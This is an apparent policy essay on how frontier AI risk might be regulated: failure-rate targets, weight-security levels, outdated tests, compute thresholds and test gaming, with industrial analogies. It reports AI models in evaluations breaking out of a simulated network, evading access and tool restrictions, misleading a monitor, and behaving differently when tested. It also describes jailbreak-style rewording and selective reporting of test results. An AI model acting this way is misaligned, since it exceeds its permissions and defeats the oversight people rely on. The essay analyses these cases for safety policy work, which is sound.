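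A target of 1 in 10,000 is less extreme than it sounds, because one attempt may involve many requests. The misuse example assumed that 1 percent of serious attempts get past the safeguards. If an attempt consists of 100 independent requests, the safeguards must fail on no more than about 1 in 10,000 requests to keep the attacker's chance of success near 1 percent. At that failure rate, an attacker who sends 10,000 independent requests has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

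Requests from real attackers are not independent, because after a refusal attackers can reword the question, divide it into harmless-looking parts or try a different language, and they keep whatever seems to work. Once somebody publishes a reliable method, others can reuse it, and the filter's failure rate against real attackers could jump from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100 percent without any change to the filter. The 30,000 clean trials would still be an accurate record of the attacks that testers tried, but they would not measure how the filter handles a method the testers had not thought of.

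Large automated tests can have the same weakness. If a program generates 30,000 prompts by varying 20 methods, all variations of one method may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test contains only 20 independent trials, which would support a limit of about 15 percent instead of 1 in 10,000.

Past test starts are a fair guide to whether a diesel generator will start in future, because nobody searches for a way to make it fail and then repeats it. Attackers do this to AI safeguards, so a better measure might be how long a skilled team needs to find a bypass that works reliably. Like the yearly break-in test for model weights described earlier, this would measure how much effort an attack takes, which matters to attackers, but not the bypass rate that the risk calculation needs.

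### What incidents can add

Real incidents could supply evidence that tests miss. In August 2026, AISI reported on an exercise in which it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

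That is a rate of 21 percent. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have had internet access, and it found three incidents involving six test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Neither figure is a general failure rate for Claude. AISI tested one model on one exercise, while Anthropic's records covered several models and many tasks, most of which probably gave a model little reason to leave the simulation. A regulator that wanted to cap the rate of such incidents would have to decide which tasks to count, and that choice could change the measured rate several thousandfold.

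Minor incidents are more common and may give earlier warning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier break-ins.

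High-hazard industries use such near misses to monitor safety, but the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* warns that they may be too loosely related to major accidents to serve as enforceable targets. There have been too few catastrophes to tell whether a model that evades a download limit is more likely to cause one.

A cap on reported incidents would also discourage developers from looking for them. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth break-in. The company found it while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another case as severe. If it had stopped after the first search, it would have reported one fewer break-in.

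Public databases have similar gaps. Jackson and colleagues note that developers tend to highlight successes over failures, and that systems for tracking software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI was involved. The state laws would probably not have required reports of Anthropic's incidents either, since no one appears to have been injured. For now, the best public data on near misses comes from companies and institutes that choose to publish it.

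### The nuclear regulator's four attributes applied to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It argued that the differences between the two can be useful, since finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. Critics often object that the two are too different to compare, but the NRC's four attributes of a performance-based approach allow a fairly specific comparison.

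Frontier AI partly meets the requirement for measurable or calculable parameters. Testers can count completed attacks and failed filters. They can also calculate a yearly risk, but on a much weaker basis than for a reactor. Reactor analysts know most of the ways their equipment can fail and take failure rates from decades of records. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can list and bound the failures of a general-purpose model in the same way, because people use it for so many purposes in so many settings. Much of the risk also depends on what attackers decide to do.

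Only some of the criteria proposed for AI models are objective. Completing all 32 steps of the attack is an objective criterion if the test and the computing budget are fixed. "Meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, a typical phrase in companies' frameworks, is not objective, because two assessors could disagree about whether the same results show it. The NRC faced a similar difficulty with "no significant risk" and resolved it by setting the limit at 0.1 percent of risks that people already face. A government could define an acceptable AI risk in the same way, but it would need a reliable estimate of the risk to compare with the limit.

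Developers easily meet the condition that companies be free to choose their means, because they can retrain a model, filter its outputs, vet its users or keep it inside the company. For a model that can carry out a full cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that access restrictions would have to reduce harmful exposure to about 1.5 percent of what unrestricted public access would create to keep the expected yearly harm below $1 billion. They stress that the figure is illustrative and rests on their own assumptions.

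The NRC also wanted this freedom to reward licensees for better results. When a target is measured by estimates, developers can instead be rewarded for more favourable estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into stages and giving each stage to different assessors, so that no group could easily steer the total towards a preferred answer. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps the attacker release it.

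The last attribute, that a missed target should not be an immediate danger, depends mostly on how the developer releases its model. If the model runs on the developer's servers and a filter starts to fail, the developer can block accounts, change the filter or withdraw the model. If anyone can download the weights, the developer has no such remedy, and a missed target that might be tolerable for a hosted model could cause irreversible harm.

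Regulators also need enough time between the first warning and a dangerous capability, and they would have had none if they had waited for a model to complete the 32-step attack. Progress has been fast. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed to complete the attack in any of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, released in April, completed it in three of the ten attempts that AISI reported that month, and in six of ten in a later evaluation.

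Partial progress through the attack gave some warning that models would soon complete it. The best models averaged 11 steps in November 2025, 16 in February and 22 in April. Judging by release dates, a threshold of 16 steps would have given about two months' notice, and a threshold of 11 about five. But average steps were an imprecise guide to how often a model would complete the attack. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 steps, but one completed the attack three times as often as the other. An early threshold would also impose safeguards on some models that could not yet carry out the attack.

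A safeguard on a model that stays on its developer's servers comes closest to having all four attributes, although adaptive attackers make the measurement less reliable. A yearly limit on catastrophic risk is furthest from having them. The risk is hard to calculate, and exceeding the limit might mean the danger is already present.

### Whether narrower targets are good enough

Regulators can act before they have reliable estimates of total risk. Nuclear regulators used surrogates such as equipment reliability for decades, and AI testers can already measure many specific failures. Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science blog that once researchers can point to an agent altering records or hiding a code change, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Anterola and colleagues make a similar case for their lowest cyber threshold. They argue that the first models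 to complete the simulated attack showed a real change in ability, which would justify stronger safeguards even if every dollar figure in their risk model were wrong.

Developers can also test safeguards against past incidents. Anthropic ran its monitors on records of its models' break-ins. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two of them. A rule could require a minimum score on a collection of such cases.

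The main objection is that a good score may have little to do with the harm. Murray and colleagues point out that a developer that measures only capabilities cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that reviewed models' reasoning after the event caught the other incidents but missed the one that mattered most, the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor. It would still have scored well on a simple count of incidents. Similarly, Davis-Besse's indicators were green while its reactor lid corroded.

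The objection is strongest when a regulator treats a pass as proof of safety. A pass does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because the danger may come from a capability, a method of attack or a type of user that the test left out. A failure is more informative. If a model completes a full cyberattack in a realistic simulation, it has a dangerous ability no matter how many attackers exist. If testers quickly find a reliable way around a filter, the filter is inadequate regardless of how the risk model is built. Failing a narrow target can therefore justify requiring more protection or delaying a release.

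Using narrow targets this way also requires someone with the power to check them. Outside testers can measure a model's performance in the simulation, but Anterola and colleagues note that checking a developer's claims about restricted access requires internal data, such as how often its identity checks accept the wrong people and how often users evade its monitoring. They say their cyber threshold is partly verifiable now but not yet enforceable, because no regulator can compel such audits against a common standard and penalise developers that fail them.

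## When do fixed safeguard requirements work, and when do they go out of date?

A regulator can order a developer to take particular precautions even if nobody can reliably measure how safe its model is. Such orders work well for protecting model weights, because experts agree on many of the controls and the weights remain a very large file from year to year. They work much less well for testing models, because a fixed test can stop being useful within a year.

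### The case for naming the control

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven US security regimes in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health care and payment cards. A security manager told them that the prescriptive rules for contractors who hold classified information were easier to understand and follow because they left little room for doubt. Such rules also suit companies that work in similar ways. The payment card industry can specify network controls in detail because merchants and banks all handle the same kind of data. Frontier developers share at least one feature, which is that they all keep very large weight files in data centres.

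Clear rules also make inspection easier, because checking a named control takes less expertise than judging a company's own security plan. But someone still has to check whether companies comply. The US Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found some that did not even require a second proof of identity at login.

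A legal requirement also binds companies that would rather not pay for security. It is expensive and can slow research, so a developer that invests in it may fall behind one that does not. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the protections for the next level of capability in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise and turned some security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. Still, competition can weaken a voluntary promise. A law that applied to every developer would remove some of that pressure, although it might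 not reach rivals abroad.

Fixed safeguard requirements are especially useful when a regulator cannot observe the result. Theft of model weights can go unnoticed, so a year without a known case is poor evidence of good security. But an inspector can check at any time whether the required controls are in place.

The usual complaint about fixed requirements is that companies stop thinking about security once they have met them. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may then assume they are secure. Compliance checks can also fail. Payment card certification relies partly on automated scans of companies' networks, and some scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which type of rule produces the best security, because too little information about companies' security is public.

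### Five levels, each set by an attacker

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights combines a target with a list of controls. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and estimated how likely each category was to succeed with each method of attack. They then defined the five security levels mentioned earlier, each by the strongest attackers that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level's list of controls includes everything on the lists for the levels below it.

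| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the controls it adds | Agreement among experts in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity at login; a log of who uses sensitive files | Broad |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers; encryption keys in a dedicated management system; outside security reviews | Broad |
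| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through a restricted software interface; approval of sensitive actions by several people; simulated attacks by an elite outside team | Disputes over details |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; encryption of weights even while in use; four independent layers of security | Deep disagreement |
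| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers | Deep disagreement |

The definitions set a goal without an exact pass mark, because "likely" to stop an attacker could mean 60 percent of the time or 99 percent. The lists are prescriptive, but a developer could complete one and still miss the goal. RAND describes the lists as estimated minimum requirements and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They are more reliable for spotting failure, because a developer that lacks many level 3 controls probably does not have level 3 security unless it has good substitutes.

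A list of required safeguards also suits the problem of theft because an attacker needs only one route to the weights, so extra strength in one place does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Encryption on the main servers does not help if a researcher has left an unprotected copy on another machine. A developer could get a high overall security score despite that gap, while a rule against storing weights on local devices addresses it directly.

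Some controls rely on the size of a model's weights, which can run to terabytes. If a hardware device lets only one megabyte a second leave the system, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. An answer to a user is only a few kilobytes, so it passes through almost at once.

### Which controls are ready for a mandate

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, so a legislature could require those controls now with little risk of requiring the wrong ones. But level 2 does not cover insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A sensible mandate would therefore also include some level 3 controls, such as central storage, the restricted interface and approval by several people. Experts disagreed about whether level 3 should be slightly stricter or looser, and about a few individual measures, but a regulator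 could settle those disputes.

Experts disagreed more deeply about safeguards above level 3. Some thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access to them, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about the hardware limit on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The most extreme views were that level 3 controls would stop every attacker and that nothing would seriously hinder a top state's best hackers. A statute that capped the number of authorised staff would therefore impose a requirement whose necessity and practicality experts dispute.

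Even when experts agree on a safeguard, a mandate will not work if the technology is not ready. Experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted while a model runs, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production use. RAND also considered security level 5 impossible to achieve at the time. Developers could not have met an immediate mandate for either. A regulator could instead have set a later deadline and funded the research.

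Even a complete set of controls on model weights leaves other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods and design knowledge that make models better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent that. RAND therefore proposes a separate set of five security levels for this knowledge.

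### What developers and governments had adopted by 2026

Developers have mostly adopted security levels as their own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published policies on severe risks. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, which include filters, vetted access and security controls. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with" RAND's level 4, but does not promise to reach that level alone. Faisal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or just below level 3 in December 2026.

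The terms of these policies also provide only weak enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

None of the frontier AI laws described earlier makes a RAND level binding. The EU code comes closest with its list of controls and permitted substitutes. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes the Illinois law as requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, but the law lets the developer choose the controls.

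More detailed standards are being developed. NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper in August 2025 on adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and in early 2026 it was collecting comments for a first public draft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers the top security level, came out in a first version in May. The group behind it has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

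People in the United States still disagree about who should be responsible for AI developers' security. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat it as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. The Trump administration has a framework for frontier models but had not published it as of mid-October. Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered. An unpublished framework lacks the main advantage of a prescriptive rule, which is that everyone knows what it requires. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards,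 similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories follow.

### Why test procedures age faster

Suppose a law requires developers to test each new model on 200 expert biology questions, without internet access or software tools, and to add safeguards if it scores above 60 percent. The rule is clear and easy to check. It might separate dangerous models from harmless ones quite well in its first year, but after that it could fail in three ways.

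- The test saturates. Once every new model scores 95 percent, the results no longer distinguish a small improvement from a large one, and every model needs the same safeguards.
- Models gain tools. If customers use a model that can search the literature, run software and work for hours, a test without tools measures something that nobody uses.
- New risks appear. A biology test reveals nothing about whether a model might sabotage its developer's research.

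Forecasts are little help in deciding how long a test will last. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026.

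A legislator who drew a straight line between Todd's two predictions would have expected AI to score above 50 percent around the start of 2028. A first review of the law scheduled for January 2028 would have come 16 months after the test had almost nothing left to measure.

The errors were even larger for unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

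Todd attributes part of the error to misreading low scores. Low scores tend to grow by multiples, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Four doublings would take the best model from 4 percent to 64 percent, so a test that looks hard enough to last for years may go out of date sooner. Todd's prediction for how long a task AI can complete was on track, and forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. But the forecasts that proved far too low were of test scores, which whoever writes a fixed test has to predict.

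Developers also struggle to set fixed procedures for themselves. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It now expects developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. This flexibility also helps a company that wants to avoid an unfavorable result, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It suggests that outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

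A law can still fix the parts of an evaluation that do not depend on current models. It can require outside testers, guarantee them a minimum of time and access, and make the developer keep records and disclose how much computing power the testers used. The EU code already has such rules, including one on taking five random samples for each evaluation. Someone would then have to choose the test again for each generation of models.

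### How a legal stand-in drifts from its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article, examines rules that use an easily measured stand-in, or proxy, for what lawmakers care about. A proxy is often useful. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but drivers and police know what it requires, whereas they could argue over what "drive safely" means. A rule becomes misspecified when its proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. It may then cover things it shouldn't, miss things it should, or both.

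The article's most useful example for AI is the US export controls on supercomputers, which were meant to keep hostile countries from using the machines to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the limit was 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, so the government raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, about 436 times the original figure.

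By then even frequent updates were not enough, because buyers could link many cheap, unrestricted computers into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers. Raising the limit had dealt with faster machines, but no limit on a single machine could achieve the purpose once buyers could build clusters. The government nevertheless kept the same measure until 2006.

Frontier AI rules use a similar proxy. President Biden's 2023 executive order applied reporting duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California used the same number in 2025. The EU applies extra scrutiny from 10^25. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that such thresholds will come to cover too many models and also miss some that matter. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers will cross the threshold with models that are no longer unusual. Better training methods will also let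 developers get the same abilities from less computing power, so some capable models will fall below it. The cost of training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

A worked example shows how fast a model can slip below the line. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a rate that Anthropic's policy uses as an illustration:

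| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | Above California's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 year later | 4 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 years later | 1.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 years later | 4.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

Other critics object to the proxy itself. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, point out that a small model can do harm if used in a sensitive setting. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also questions whether the measure will stay useful. Training thresholds also miss the computing power a model uses after release. Models did better in the simulated network attack described earlier when testers gave them more tokens, but the extra computing this required doesn't count as training.

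The threshold has survived partly because it is convenient. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but cannot test a model's abilities until the model exists. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using the number only as a filter to trigger closer scrutiny. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then faces only some extra testing and paperwork, but a dangerous model below it may still escape scrutiny altogether. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

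### What it costs to keep a rule current

Drafters can start by writing a rule's purpose into its text, so that courts can refer to it when the proxy fails. A 1992 US law on home music recording shows what can happen otherwise. Congress wrote it for digital tape recorders and excluded copies on computer hard drives. When MP3 players arrived, a court recognised that exempting them would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but followed the wording. A purpose clause might have changed the result, though there is little evidence on how well such clauses work. The drawback is that a company that obeys the literal text can no longer be sure that it has complied.

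Legislators can also let an agency set the numbers and lists. US agencies normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. They can sometimes skip steps, but they risk losing in court. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified two of its chips to fall outside the limits. The department closed this loophole in October 2023 with a rule that took effect within a week. That was very quick by regulatory standards, but the loophole had lasted about a year. Chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the old limits suddenly became illegal to sell in China.

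An agency may also fail to update a rule even when it has the power to do so. Mitch and colleagues report that a review of the US programme for high-risk chemical sites found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. That programme used 18 performance-based standards and let sites choose their own measures, so flexible requirements can also go out of date.

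Scheduled reviews are meant to prevent such neglect. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to pass them. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that US agencies often treat reviews as a formality, although reviews work well in some other countries. Reviews also take staff time and delay updates. As with the leak tests at nuclear plants, the average delay is half the interval between reviews, so reviews every two years mean an average delay of one year. More frequent reviews shorten the delay but give companies less time to rely on any one version.

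An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule lapses unless they renew it. But they may fail to renew a rule that is still useful. The legal authority for the chemical programme expired in 2023, and the government could no longer enforce any of it. Expiry dates could be particularly harmful to weight security, since RAND expects some of the measures for its highest levels to take years. A developer may hesitate to rebuild its data centres for a rule that could lapse in two years. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting only a numerical threshold expire, such as 10^26 operations, while the duty to protect weights continues.

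Finally, a law can require companies to follow the latest version of an outside standard. The electricity industry drafts security standards for the US grid, and the federal government then approves and enforces them. This brings in technical expertise and avoids a new statute for every change. But companies that help write a standard have a reason to keep compliance cheap, and a 2019 government review found that the grid standards did not fully cover recognised best practice. With automatic updates, neither legislators nor companies know what the law will require in three years. If the law instead names one edition, companies know exactly what to do, but the rule starts to go out of date as soon as that edition is published.

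## How can a company pass the test or follow the rule without being safer?

Even an up-to-date rule can fail if companies find ways to comply without reducing the harm. A company can do well in the official test under a performance-based rule and badly everywhere else, or complete every step required by a prescriptive rule while ignoring the danger those steps were meant to address. Both failures have occurred on a large scale in other industries. There is less evidence from AI, and most of it concerns developers who publish only their best scores.

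### Truck engines that ran cleanly in test conditions

In the 1990s, US truck engines had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that contribute to smog and can cause premature death. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked them with a 20-minute laboratory test. The test simulated only city driving, according to *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004).

By then, computers controlled when fuel entered an engine's cylinders. Injecting it later reduces nitrogen oxides but uses more fuel. Manufacturers programmed their engines to inject late in conditions like those of the test and earlier during steady highway driving. The EPA estimated that this improved fuel economy by 4 to 8 percent.

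On the highway, the diesel engines emitted up to three times the limit, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). Seven companies with 95 percent of the market had sold about 1.3 million of them. In 1998 alone, the engines emitted 1.3 million tons of excess nitrogen oxides, the same amount as 65 million extra cars. The pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

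The EPA says it discovered the problem in 1997. Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reports that one company's engine failed the standard test, which gave the agency a reason to examine it more rigorously. The agency also began measuring emissions from trucks on the road, then found that other companies were doing the same thing. The seven manufacturers settled in 1998, agreeing to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties and to spend an estimated $850 million or more on cleaner engines, repairs, recalls and new tests.

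The companies denied breaking the law. They argued that the numerical limit applied only under the conditions the test represented, and that the EPA had known about their designs for years. Morriss and colleagues, whose research was partly funded by the engine maker Caterpillar, found considerable support for the second claim. In 1991, for example, Mercedes-Benz showed EPA officials data on a competitor's engine that changed its timing after running longer than the test lasted. The EPA maintains that it did not know before 1997.

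The legal question was difficult because every engine computer adjusts to conditions, sometimes to protect the engine from damage. The law banned devices designed to defeat emission controls, but EPA staff had struggled since 1972 to distinguish them from ordinary adjustments. Caterpillar told the agency in 1978 that "manufacturers have no choice but to design engines to meet whatever test is prescribed". That fairly describes what a company will do if the regulator enforces a limit with a single predictable test.

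### Volkswagen's hidden software

Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested for emissions and turned the full controls on only then, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides.

Outsiders found the discrepancy while investigating something else. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to tell European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It hired researchers at West Virginia University for about $69,000 (conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

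The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports measurements from three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments and driven on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, yet both met it on the standard test in a California state laboratory. The third car met the limit except on hilly rural roads, which weakened the argument that no diesel car could be clean outside a laboratory.

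The ICCT published the results in 2014 and informed the regulators. The EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating in September 2015, and in January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts. Coglianese and Nash argue that the EPA could easily have anticipated the scandal, because truck manufacturers had used the same method in the 1990s.

An ICCT study of 11 major vehicle markets (2017) found that diesel cars and other light vehicles certified in laboratories emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit in real use, and heavy vehicles 1.45 times. Deliberate cheating is only part of the problem. A manufacturer can contribute to these averages without secret software by designing a vehicle to perform best in the conditions that the regulator tests.

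A company can also pass a test honestly and still cause a harm that the test does not cover. Early US tests of air bags used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* reports that air bags that passed these tests created additional risks for children and smaller adults, and that regulators later had to write a more sophisticated test. An AI rule that measured only how often a model refuses dangerous biology questions could have a similar flaw, because a developer could pass by making the model refuse legitimate medical researchers too.

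### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 introduced a performance-based code that set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders choose their own materials and methods. The checks on their work were so weak that builders did not need to game a test.

*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) explains that the code specified little about how a building should keep water out. The Act specified no inspections during construction. A developer could have a building certified by the local council or by a private certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept. Many private certifiers were poorly trained, and neither they nor the councils could judge how new types of wall cladding would perform. Developers could also choose to build where the council was lenient. From the mid-1990s, water damage began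 to appear in apartment blocks and expensive houses, particularly those covered in a kind of synthetic stucco.

A PwC report estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion, according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*. A panel of building experts thought 89,000 homes would fail, at a cost of almost $23 billion. AUT's later article *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem* uses a figure of $47 billion. PwC estimated that homeowners were paying 69 percent of the cost, councils about 25 percent, and builders, developers and other parties 4 percent, so the companies that had chosen the cheap designs bore very little of the loss.

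May does not blame the performance-based code itself. Similar cladding also caused trouble in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. Authorities there responded sooner than those in New Zealand, where the defects spread until they became a national crisis. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canada had updated its building code.

*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the New Zealand system, puts more of the blame on the change in rules. Under the old standards, building methods changed in small steps and the industry learned from each one. The new code allowed much larger changes, but New Zealand did not develop institutions that could judge them. The two accounts are compatible. If a performance-based rule lets companies use unfamiliar methods, the regulator needs better checks than it did before, and New Zealand had introduced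 weaker ones. In 2004, the country replaced the system with a more conservative one that was still performance-based.

### Meat plants that only had to run the tests

Companies can also follow a prescribed procedure without acting on what it reveals. In 1993, an outbreak of *E. coli* at Jack in the Box restaurants killed four children and made about 400 other people ill. In response, the US government introduced a new inspection system for meat and poultry in 1997. The system as a whole is management-based, since each plant has to find and control the points where contamination could occur. But it includes a prescriptive requirement that plants write and carry out a programme of *E. coli* tests.

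According to May, inspectors checked that plants did the tests but did not check the results. The government had published criteria for good results but could not enforce them, because it lacked the scientific data to set a proper standard. A plant could therefore comply with the testing requirement even if its own tests kept finding contamination.

The same system treated salmonella differently. Government inspectors took the samples, government laboratories analysed them, and plants had to meet an enforceable standard. The government had enough research on salmonella to say what level was acceptable.

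Inspectors failed to act on repeated problems at a ConAgra beef plant from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak. The case shows that regular testing and inspection can continue for well over a year without anyone correcting the problem. It does not prove that the testing requirement caused the outbreak, since critics blamed the new system as a whole.

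The state AI laws resemble the *E. coli* requirement more than the salmonella standard. An official can confirm that a large developer assessed its catastrophic risks and published a summary, but cannot penalise the developer merely because the result was alarming.

### Have AI developers gamed their tests?

The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that developers often cite. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

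In the researchers' simulation, a developer that tested 20 versions raised its expected best score by about 50 points. A 50-point lead on the site's scale means winning about 57 percent of direct comparisons instead of half. A weaker family of models could therefore outrank a stronger one whose developer had submitted only one version. Part of the gain may come from a version that is better at pleasing the site's visitors, and part from luck in the voting.

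This is good evidence of selective reporting, but the ranking measures popularity, not safety, and developers wanted high scores. Under a rule that requires more safeguards once a model can carry out a cyberattack, a developer would want a low score, and selective reporting would also work to get one.

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack 20 percent of the time, and the rule exempts any model that fails ten attempts in a row. An honest developer that runs one set of ten attempts has about an 11 percent chance of qualifying for the exemption. If a developer can run many sets and report only the most favourable, its chances improve quickly:

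| Sets of ten attempts run | Chance that at least one set has no successful attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 90% |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. A report that leaves out runs might violate the state laws' ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator would first have to learn that the runs were missing.

Developers could also choose favourable test conditions. Models do better in the simulated network attack with more tokens, so a developer that wanted a low score could use a small token budget. It could also train a model to refuse the exact questions in a well-known safety test, while the model still answered reworded versions. Both methods are technically plausible, but it is conjecture that any developer has used them to avoid safeguards. There is some evidence against this, since Anthropic published its models'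 break-ins even though the results embarrassed the company.

Deliberate tuning to pass a test would be harder to prove in AI than it was at Volkswagen, where investigators could look for software that recognised the test. A developer has good reasons to train a model on examples of dangerous requests, and this training changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else. Investigators would probably need the training data and internal messages to tell whether the developer was trying to pass the test or make the model safer. A model that recognises tests can also behave more safely in them than in ordinary use, even if the developer never intended it to.

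### What makes gaming harder

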